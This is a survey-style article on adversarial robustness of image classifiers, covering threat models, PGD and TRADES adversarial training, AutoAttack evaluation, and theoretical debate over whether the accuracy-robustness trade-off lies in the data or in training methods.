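# Network architecture, optimisation and generalisation techniques for adversarial robustness without loss of accuracy

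## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the two accuracies

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning classifier to classify an input correctly when someone has slightly altered it to make the classifier fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classification, where a neural network's accuracy can drop from about 95% on ordinary test images to zero when the images are altered in ways a person would hardly notice. The standard remedy is to train the network on altered images, which helps a good deal but usually makes it get more ordinary images wrong.

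An adversarial example is an input that has been altered so slightly that it looks almost the same as the original, but that a network mislabels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported such examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found them by searching for a small perturbation to an image that maximised the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also make a second network, trained on a different part of the data, mislabel the image, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

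*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) partly explains adversarial examples using a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its n inputs. If an attacker shifts every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. Each input changes by only ε, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs, and even a tiny colour image has thousands. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have the same weakness because they are built from components that behave mostly linearly, which makes them easier to train.

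### Threat models

A robustness figure is meaningful only for a specified threat model, the set of changes the attacker may make. The literature mostly uses two threat models, both of which limit the perturbation δ, the list of changes to all the pixel values. The ℓ∞ model limits the largest single change, max |δᵢ| ≤ ε, while the ℓ2 model limits the overall length, √(Σδᵢ²) ≤ ε.

Image files commonly store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value at once by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. An image of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 such values. For an image of this size, an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half the full range if the others stay the same, or change all of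 them by about 2.3 steps each. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so the two limits allow quite different attacks.

These budgets are conventions. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use 8/255 and 0.5 for small images and 4/255 for larger photographs, because changes of this size should not alter the true label. They also assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the network completely. They concede that withstanding such perturbations is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since a real attacker could also rotate or recolour the picture, which no ε covers.

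### The images and the networks

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which contain 32 × 32 colour images in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Each dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs, is a harder test and requires more computation. Researchers usually use a version with 1,000 classes.

The networks are mostly residual networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces one channel, a map of where its pattern occurs. A residual block wraps a few such layers in a shortcut:

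$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathcal{F}(x_l, \mathcal{W}_l)$$

The block adds a learned correction 𝓕, with weights 𝓦, to its input. In the basic version, 𝓕 consists of two 3 × 3 convolutions, each preceded by batch normalisation and a ReLU. Batch normalisation rescales the values in a channel to a common mean and spread, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, found that giving residual blocks more channels worked better than stacking more blocks. In their notation, which is still in use, WRN-d-k is a wide residual network (WideResNet) with d convolutional layers and k times the basic number of channels. It has a 16-channel convolution followed by three groups of blocks with 16k, 32k and 64k channels, and it shrinks the image from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 to 8 × 8 along the way. With N blocks per group, the depth is 6N + 4 (*The Impact of Neural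 Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, 2019), so WRN-28-10 has four blocks per group and WRN-34-10 has five. WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million weights, and the three extra blocks in WRN-34-10 together add nearly 10 million more.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on image x with label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

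$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Standard adversarial training solves a min-max problem. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most for fixed weights, and the outer minimisation trains the weights to keep the loss low even under the worst such perturbation.

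Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. The attack keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the same amount α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. For the earlier red value of 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2 in units of 1/255, the attack might start from a random permitted point such as 123. If raising the value keeps raising the loss, it goes to 125, 127 and then 129, and the projection returns it to 128.

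For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven such steps on each batch of images, then updated the weights as though the perturbed images were the training data. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient taken at the inner maximum is a valid direction for the outer problem. The theorem's assumptions fail here, since ReLUs make the loss non-smooth and seven steps do not find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues defended the procedure on empirical grounds, because the adversarial loss still fell steadily. The repeated attack makes the method slow. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) estimates that it is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

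Taking several steps mattered. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a digit classifier on a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and cut its error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that for large ε a network trained this way learns to handle FGSM examples but has no robustness to PGD. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around an image, it ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better. This has held up fairly well for networks trained on PGD examples, but PGD has sometimes been a poor test of other defences.

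Mądry and colleagues' loss never uses the unperturbed image. Zhang and colleagues brought it back by splitting the robust error in two. An attacker succeeds on an image either because the network gets it wrong already, or because the network gets it right but the decision boundary, where its answer changes, runs within ε of it. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

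Here f(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities and D measures how much two such vectors differ. Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ and use the cross-entropy for D. Other papers, such as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), write β and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The β term penalises changes in the network's output within the neighbourhood of x. It does not involve the label, so training can also use unlabelled images.

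The weight β sets the balance between the two accuracies. Zhang and colleagues varied it for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and attacked the results with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031, just under 8/255:

| β | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

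Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers ordinary accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers ordinary accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6. Tuning β selects a point on this trade-off curve, and getting a better curve requires changing something else.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. An image that the network gets wrong before any attack counts against both, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

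Accuracy under the strongest attack tried is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because finding the true value would require checking every permitted perturbation, which is computationally intractable in general. A stronger attack can lower this bound. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

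*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune, to stop each paper from choosing its own attack. The first, APGD-CE, is a version of PGD that uses the usual cross-entropy loss and sets its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far.

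The next attack runs the same algorithm on a different loss, for a reason that matters throughout this field. Multiply a network's raw class scores z by a large constant and every decision stays the same, but the probability of the predicted class rounds to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and the network looks robust. This is a case of gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without making the decisions any more stable. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) is immune to such rescaling:

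$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j\neq y} z_j - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator of the DLR loss is the score of the best wrong class minus that of the correct class y, so it is positive when the attack succeeds. The denominator is the gap between the highest score, z₍₁₎, and the third-highest, z₍₃₎. AutoAttack uses a variant that pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn. On one published defence, APGD-CE left 79.67% of the test images correctly classified, while the DLR attack left 41.16%.

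Of the remaining two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again trying nine target classes. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack, using up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The accuracy of the network of Mądry and colleagues was 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% under the four attacks separately. It was lower under all four together, at 44.04%, because the attacks do not all succeed on the same images. The figure previously reported for this network was 47.04%.

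RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies this test. It lists each network's clean accuracy, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has reached, the architecture, and any extra training data. Croce and colleagues exclude networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these defences often obstruct the attack without adding much robustness. They also flag an entry when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should not lower accuracy that much further. When it does, the entry needs an adaptive attack, which is designed for that particular defence.

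### The trade-off in two rows

In April 2026 the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, had 99 rows. An ordinarily trained WRN-28-10 was last, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy (accuracy under attack). The adversarially trained WRN-34-10 of Mądry and colleagues was 79th, with 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 44.04 points and lowered clean accuracy by 7.64 points.

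The comparison is rough. The robust network is the larger of the two, but size does not explain the gap, since Zhang and colleagues got 95.29% clean accuracy from a WRN-34-10 with ordinary training. The robust result is also an early one, and the leading entry now has more than 93% clean and more than 73% robust accuracy. TRADES at β = 6, also with a WRN-34-10, has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy (for ε = 0.031). It is more robust than the early result but less robust than the leading entry, and its clean accuracy is about two points below the early result's.

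Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off is not inherent but comes from current methods, partly because images of different classes in the standard datasets are more than twice the usual attack radius apart. They observed that researchers had developed a series of new loss functions for robustness, while network topologies, optimisation methods and generalisation tools (techniques such as dropout that help a network do well on unseen images) were still tailored to accuracy alone. There was already some reason to suspect the architecture. Mądry and colleagues had found that a small network could learn an accurate classifier by ordinary training but gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. The question is then how much clean and robust accuracy can be recovered by changing the rest of the training process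 while the loss is fixed, at PGD training or at TRADES with a given β, and how much of the gain remains under a strong attack.

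## Whether the trade-off lies in the data or in the training

If accuracy and robustness conflict in the images themselves, a better architecture or optimiser can at most bring a network up to a limit set by the data. If the conflict comes from how networks are trained, such improvements might remove it. Proofs exist for both views, but they don't contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions about the data. Most of the disagreement is over which assumptions fit images.

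### One reliable feature and many fragile ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which the conflict is unavoidable. Each example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and d + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

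With p = 0.95, the first feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is η for one class and −η for the other. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature gives the right label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. To maximise clean accuracy alone, a classifier should therefore average the weak features.

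An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average then gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot flip the sign of the first feature, which would take a change of at least 1, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p) against this attacker, which is 19δ for p = 0.95. At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, and at 96% it is at most 76%.

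The factor of 19 is the ratio of examples whose first feature is right (95%) to those whose first feature is wrong (5%). To get above 95% clean accuracy, a classifier must be right on some of the 5%, which means relying on the weak features over the first. The attacker can take an example whose first feature is right and shift its weak features until it looks like one of the 5% from the other class. The classifier follows the weak features in both cases, so it gets the shifted example wrong.

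More training data would not help, because the bound covers every classifier, including the best possible one for a fully known distribution. The bound does not show whether images resemble this distribution. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier put weight even on pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. These results are suggestive, but they concern linear models on an easy dataset.

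### Classes that lie far apart

A dataset is r-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart. To measure this separation, Yang and colleagues computed the ℓ∞ distance from every training and test image to the nearest training image of another class. The datasets included SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet into nine classes.

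| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual attack limit ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106 (half of 0.212), more than three times the usual ε. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

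Yang and colleagues then proved that r-separated classes always allow a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust up to r. Write 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ for the set of all possible examples of class i, and define one score per class:

$$f(x)_i = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)})}{r}, \qquad g(x) = \arg\min_i f(x)_i$$

The classifier g picks the class with the lowest score, which is the nearest class. By the triangle inequality, moving x by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most that much. Each score therefore changes by at most the distance moved divided by r, so f is locally Lipschitz with constant 1/r. An unperturbed example of class y has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other, since the other classes are at least 2r away. A perturbation smaller than r keeps the first score below 1 and the others above 1, so the correct class still has the lowest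 score.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose an "image" is a single grey level, with dark images between 0 and 0.2 and light ones between 0.5 and 0.8. The gap is 0.3, so r = 0.15. A dark image at 0.2 has scores of 0 for dark and 0.3/0.15 = 2 for light. If an attacker moves it to 0.3, the scores become 0.67 and 1.33, and the answer is still dark. The boundary is at 0.35, so no shift under 0.15 can succeed. A classifier with its boundary at 0.21 would be just as accurate on unperturbed images, but a shift of 0.02 could defeat it.

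On this basis, Yang and colleagues rejected Tsipras and colleagues' task as a model of images. They pointed out that its classes overlap, and so are not r-separated, because the first feature is sometimes wrong and normal distributions have no outer limit. The task's bound also holds only when ε is at least the distance between the class means, whereas typical attacks on images are much smaller than the separation between image classes.

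Generalising from measured images to whole classes is the weak step here, because the theorem requires the full set of possible examples and the table describes only finite samples. A finite sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would look separated too. Two examples with opposite labels differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The chance that a given feature differs by less than 1 is about 52%, so the chance that all 10,000 do is 0.52 to the power 10,000, which is effectively zero. Every opposite pair in a realistic sample would be more than 1 apart, against an attack of 0.06, even though the conflict provably exists. Large distances between sampled images are therefore consistent with either view.

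A control experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they reassigned the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, so the real classes are better separated than random ones. But 0.125 is still about four times ε, and the theorem needs only twice ε. A robust and perfectly accurate classifier therefore exists for the randomly labelled images too, but nobody could learn it from a training set, because random training labels carry no information about random test labels. The average distance hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. With ten random labels, the image nearest to a given image usually has a different label, so the small change implies that the nearest image of another real class is typically not much further away than the nearest image of any kind.

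Yang and colleagues wrote that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution, only that close pairs are too rare to show up in the test sets. To show that ordinary networks can at least represent the right function on these images, they trained networks on the test set. A WRN-40-10 reached 100% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99.99% under attack. The network therefore has enough capacity for those 10,000 images, but this doesn't show that training could find such a function without seeing them.

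Human vision offers another argument that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* points out that people cannot see these perturbations, so their answers do not change. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people do not respond to. I find the human argument the more convincing of the two for ordinary photographs, but it does not show that a robust classifier can gain the last few points of accuracy, which are what the trade-off is about.

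### How smooth and how general the trained networks were

Yang and colleagues suspected that, if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training misses it because the methods either fail to make networks locally smooth or fail to generalise. To estimate smoothness, they searched around each test image for the perturbation with the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, and averaged these ratios across images. They compared adversarial training and TRADES with ordinary training, gradient regularisation, locally linear regularisation and robust self-training. Gradient regularisation penalises a large gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and locally linear regularisation penalises curvature of the loss near the image. Robust self-training, in the version they used, adds the ordinary loss to λ times the adversarial loss.

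These are their CIFAR-10 results for a WRN-40-10 at ε = 0.031, under ten steps of PGD:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, test | PGD accuracy, training | Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 425.71 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 25.26% | 28.53 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.44% | 22.05% | 26.55% | 94.68 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 83.87% | 41.75% | 85.29% | 23.80 |
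| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 93.45% | 26.23 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 91.23% | 13.05 |

The three most robust methods also gave the smoothest networks, and Yang and colleagues read this as a link between smoothness and robustness. The link is loose, since gradient regularisation gave nearly the same Lipschitz estimate as adversarial training but half the robust accuracy. It also had the lowest clean accuracy of all the methods. Some networks enforce a Lipschitz bound by construction, which is a different approach from relying on a training penalty to produce one.

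An adversarially trained network classified 93.45% of the training images correctly under attack, but only 43.51% of the test images. It had learned a function that was robust on the training images, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones.

Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. They used a rate of 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on SVHN. Each cell gives the accuracy without dropout, then with it.

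| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | SVHN, clean | SVHN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 → 93.87% | 0.00 → 0.00% | 95.85 → 96.66% | 2.66 → 1.52% |
| Adversarial training | 83.51 → 85.20% | 43.51 → 43.07% | 91.68 → 93.05% | 54.17 → 57.90% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 83.87 → 85.49% | 41.75 → 40.24% | 92.39 → 95.19% | 51.39 → 55.22% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55 → 86.43% | 46.63 → 49.01% | 91.85 → 94.10% | 54.37 → 62.41% |
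| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 → 84.69% | 48.58 → 52.32% | 91.83 → 93.46% | 58.12 → 63.24% |

On SVHN, dropout improved both clean and robust accuracy for every robust method. For TRADES at β = 3, it narrowed the gap in clean accuracy from 4.0 points to 2.6, measured each time against ordinary training with the same dropout setting. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10, where it raised robust accuracy only for TRADES and narrowed the gap at β = 3 only from 8.3 points to 7.4.

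Dropout narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy in every robust case, but not always by raising test accuracy. With robust self-training on CIFAR-10, PGD accuracy on the training images fell from 85.29% to 73.31% and test accuracy also fell slightly, so the network fitted its training images less well without generalising better. Dropout was more useful with TRADES at β = 6, where training accuracy fell by about 12 points but test accuracy rose by nearly 4.

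That last gain also appeared under a stronger attack. When Yang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a multi-targeted attack, which runs 20 steps towards each wrong class, dropout raised the robust accuracy of TRADES at β = 6 from 46.05% to 49.72%. However, they ran each experiment once and did not use AutoAttack. They also trained without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, so dropout may have provided some of the regularisation that weight decay normally provides.

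The paper ends by calling for customised optimisation methods, better generalisation tools and network topologies found by architecture search, alongside losses that encourage robustness and smoothness. Its only evidence on topology is one comparison on MNIST. With TRADES at β = 6, a network with two convolutional layers had 97.54% clean accuracy and 93.68% PGD accuracy, while one with four convolutional layers and an extra fully connected layer had 99.59% and 98.73%. The larger network had 99.51% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so TRADES did not lower it. MNIST is a very easy dataset, but this is the kind of result we would expect if the argument is right.

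### Learning from a limited sample

The classifier g measures distances to whole classes, but a learner has only examples. In the grey-level case, suppose the training set contains one dark image at 0 and one light image at 0.5. Measuring distance to these two puts the boundary at 0.25 instead of 0.35. Clean accuracy is still 100%, but a shift of 0.06, well below the 0.15 that the theorem guarantees, is enough to get the dark image at 0.2 misclassified. Yang and colleagues noted that g matches a nearest-neighbour classifier only in the limit of infinite data.

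Robustness can require far more training data than clean accuracy does. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of points in d dimensions, centred on θ and −θ, where each coordinate of θ is around 1 in size and the noise in each coordinate is around d^(1/4). They proved that one training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For robustness to an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, about ε²√d examples are enough, and any learning algorithm needs at least roughly that number divided by log d.

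A short calculation explains the scaling. The natural classifier averages the n training examples, each multiplied by its label, to get weights w. A new example then scores about d in favour of the correct class. An attacker who shifts each coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers this score reduces it by ε times the sum of all |wⱼ|. With few examples the weights are mostly noise of size d^(1/4)/√n, so the reduction is about ε·d·d^(1/4)/√n. This stays below d only if n exceeds ε²√d. The noise has little effect on clean examples because it mostly cancels, but the attacker chooses the direction of each shift so that the noise adds up across coordinates.

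A robust and accurate classifier exists in this model, since θ itself would serve as the weights. The only difficulty is finding it, so the model fits the position of Yang and colleagues better than the task of Tsipras and colleagues does.

Schmidt and colleagues also found a case in which changing the classifier removes the need for extra data. If every input is +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each input to +1 or −1 erases any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is enough again. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer sharply reduced the data needed there. There is no such shortcut for CIFAR-10. The architecture can therefore affect how much data is needed, but only when the data have a structure it can use.

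A shortage of data can also lower clean accuracy, which the result of Schmidt and colleagues does not address. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff* illustrates this with linear regression in three dimensions, where the true function has no clean or robust error. Training selects the weights with the smallest Euclidean length that fit the data exactly. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The fitted weights are then (0, 0, 1), which are wrong only in the first weight. If a second input, (1, 1, 0), is added with its correct value of 1, the fitted weights become (0.5, 0.5, 1). This halves the error in the first weight but introduces an error in the second. If inputs have variance 10 along the second direction and 1 along the first, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The correct extra data makes predictions worse because keeping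 the weights small puts half of the correction on the second weight, where errors matter more. Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled points, and it may do similar harm when there are too few images to determine the function.

If this is what happens in practice, the drop in accuracy should shrink as the dataset grows, and on CIFAR-10 it did. Tsipras and colleagues had seen an apparently opposite pattern, in which adversarial training improved clean accuracy on very small training sets, mostly on MNIST, and reduced it on larger ones. Both patterns can hold. In a theoretical analysis described in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Min and colleagues (2020) found that for weak attacks the drop first grows with the amount of data, then shrinks, and finally vanishes.

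The remedy that the paper proposes is the full version of robust self-training. An ordinary network first labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains robustly on the labelled and unlabelled images together. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, this provably never raises the clean error, and it makes the robust error equal to the clean error. With a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and 500,000 unlabelled images, the results under 20 steps of PGD were:

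| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With the extra images, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 3.4 points instead of 7.9, and robust accuracy rose by 12.7 points. The 3.4-point figure slightly understates the remaining drop, because ordinary self-training on the same unlabelled images reached 96.4%, which is 4.6 points higher than the adversarially trained model. Even so, this is the best evidence here that much of the drop comes from limited data. Yang and colleagues used the same loss function without the unlabelled images and saw no comparable gain.

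### Networks that may be too small

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, accepted Yang and colleagues' point that separated classes allow a robust classifier, and asked how large a ReLU network must be to represent one. A number of weights roughly proportional to N × d is enough for a finite training set of N images, but they proved that the number needed for all possible images can be exponential in d, even when a flat plane separates the two classes.

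Their construction starts with a grid of points on the plane where the last coordinate equals ½. They move each point slightly above or below the plane, in an arbitrary pattern, and label it by its side. The classes are well separated because neighbouring grid points are far apart, and a linear classifier that reads only the last coordinate is perfectly accurate. But an attacker can undo the small move. A robust classifier therefore has to determine each label from the point's grid position, and because the pattern is arbitrary, it has to store the label of every position. With the dimension and measured separation of CIFAR-10, the grid would have 4 to the power 3,071 positions. A network with too few weights cannot produce enough different patterns, so for some patterns its robust error stays above a fixed positive level.

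Li and colleagues conjectured that real networks have poor robust test accuracy because of this limit on what they can express, rather than because of the training algorithms. Their theorem is about the worst case. They also proved that if classes are separated but have no other structure, even clean accuracy can require exponentially large networks. Moderate-sized networks classify images well, so images must have helpful structure. One candidate is low intrinsic dimension. If images vary in only k independent ways, with k far below d, a network of size exponential in roughly k is enough. A network that large may also be necessary. Nobody knows k for natural photographs with much confidence.

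The self-training results are evidence against the conjecture at the accuracies of that time. A WRN-28-10 gained 12.7 points of robust accuracy from extra images with no change in size, so its size cannot have limited it to 45.8%. Size could still matter at higher accuracies. Bubeck and Sellke's law, which links a network's size to how smoothly it can fit its training data, is another reason to expect robust networks to need to be large.

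### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Recent proofs still support both sides. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the best robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. It proves that, for two classes and classifiers of any form, their decision regions differ by a distance of at most order ε or √ε, depending on how regular the Bayes classifier is. This supports Yang and colleagues without requiring the classes to be separated. However, the result only limits how far the decision regions move, and the number of images misclassified as a result depends on how many lie near the boundary.

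By contrast, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that when classes are drawn from overlapping normal distributions, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by a constant amount even with unlimited data, except in one special case. The two results are compatible because the constant may depend on ε and the second theorem covers only one restricted family of models.

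According to *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025), ordinary training ends up with fragile features because fitting a dataset robustly can be much harder than just fitting it. A network that minimises its training loss therefore learns the simple features first and ignores the complex robust ones. This is consistent with a fallback argument from Tsipras and colleagues (2018) that, even if a perfect classifier exists, today's networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile features, which adversarial training removes without supplying better ones.

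Another response, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), is to let a small proportion of the permitted perturbations change the network's answer. This relaxed goal requires no more examples than ordinary learning, whereas learning to resist every perturbation can require arbitrarily many. A network that meets only the relaxed goal could still fail AutoAttack, which succeeds if it finds a single perturbation that changes the answer.

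*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) attributes part of the trade-off to the network's last layer. The usual fully connected layer scores each class by a weighted sum of the network's internal features. Wang replaced it with a layer that picks the class whose average feature vector is nearest to the image's, much as the classifier g picks the nearest class in pixel space. In an ordinarily trained 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the new layer kept high accuracy under small perturbations that made the usual layer's accuracy collapse, but it was worse at telling classes apart on clean images. APGD was the only attack used in the comparison, so gradient masking may account for part of the difference.

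## The size of the accuracy cost and the ways robustness is overstated

The accuracy cost of a robust network is how far its clean accuracy falls below that of an ordinarily trained reference network, so it depends on the reference chosen. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy. That is 1.1 points below the ordinary WRN-28-10 on the same leaderboard (94.78%), 2.3 points below a better-trained WRN-28-10 (96.00%), and 5.8 points below the best ordinary classifier of any kind (99.50%). Robust accuracy is just as easy to misread, because it depends on which attacks were used to test the network.

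### Which ordinary network to compare with

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated the cost for 186 robust networks from RobustBench. Most robustness papers report the clean and robust accuracy of their own network and leave out what ordinary training would have achieved. Bunzel took the best, median and top-ten ordinary accuracies from Papers with Code, a site that collected published results, and also looked up the ordinary accuracy of each robust network's own architecture. These are the mean costs in percentage points:

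| Threat model | Robust networks | Against the best ordinary network | Against the same or a related architecture | Against exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 networks) |

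Much of the gap in clean accuracy between robust networks and the best ordinary network therefore comes from the architecture and its training data rather than from robustness. For example, the best ordinary ImageNet classifier has 91.00% clean accuracy, while the median architecture in the robust group reaches 83.12% with ordinary training.

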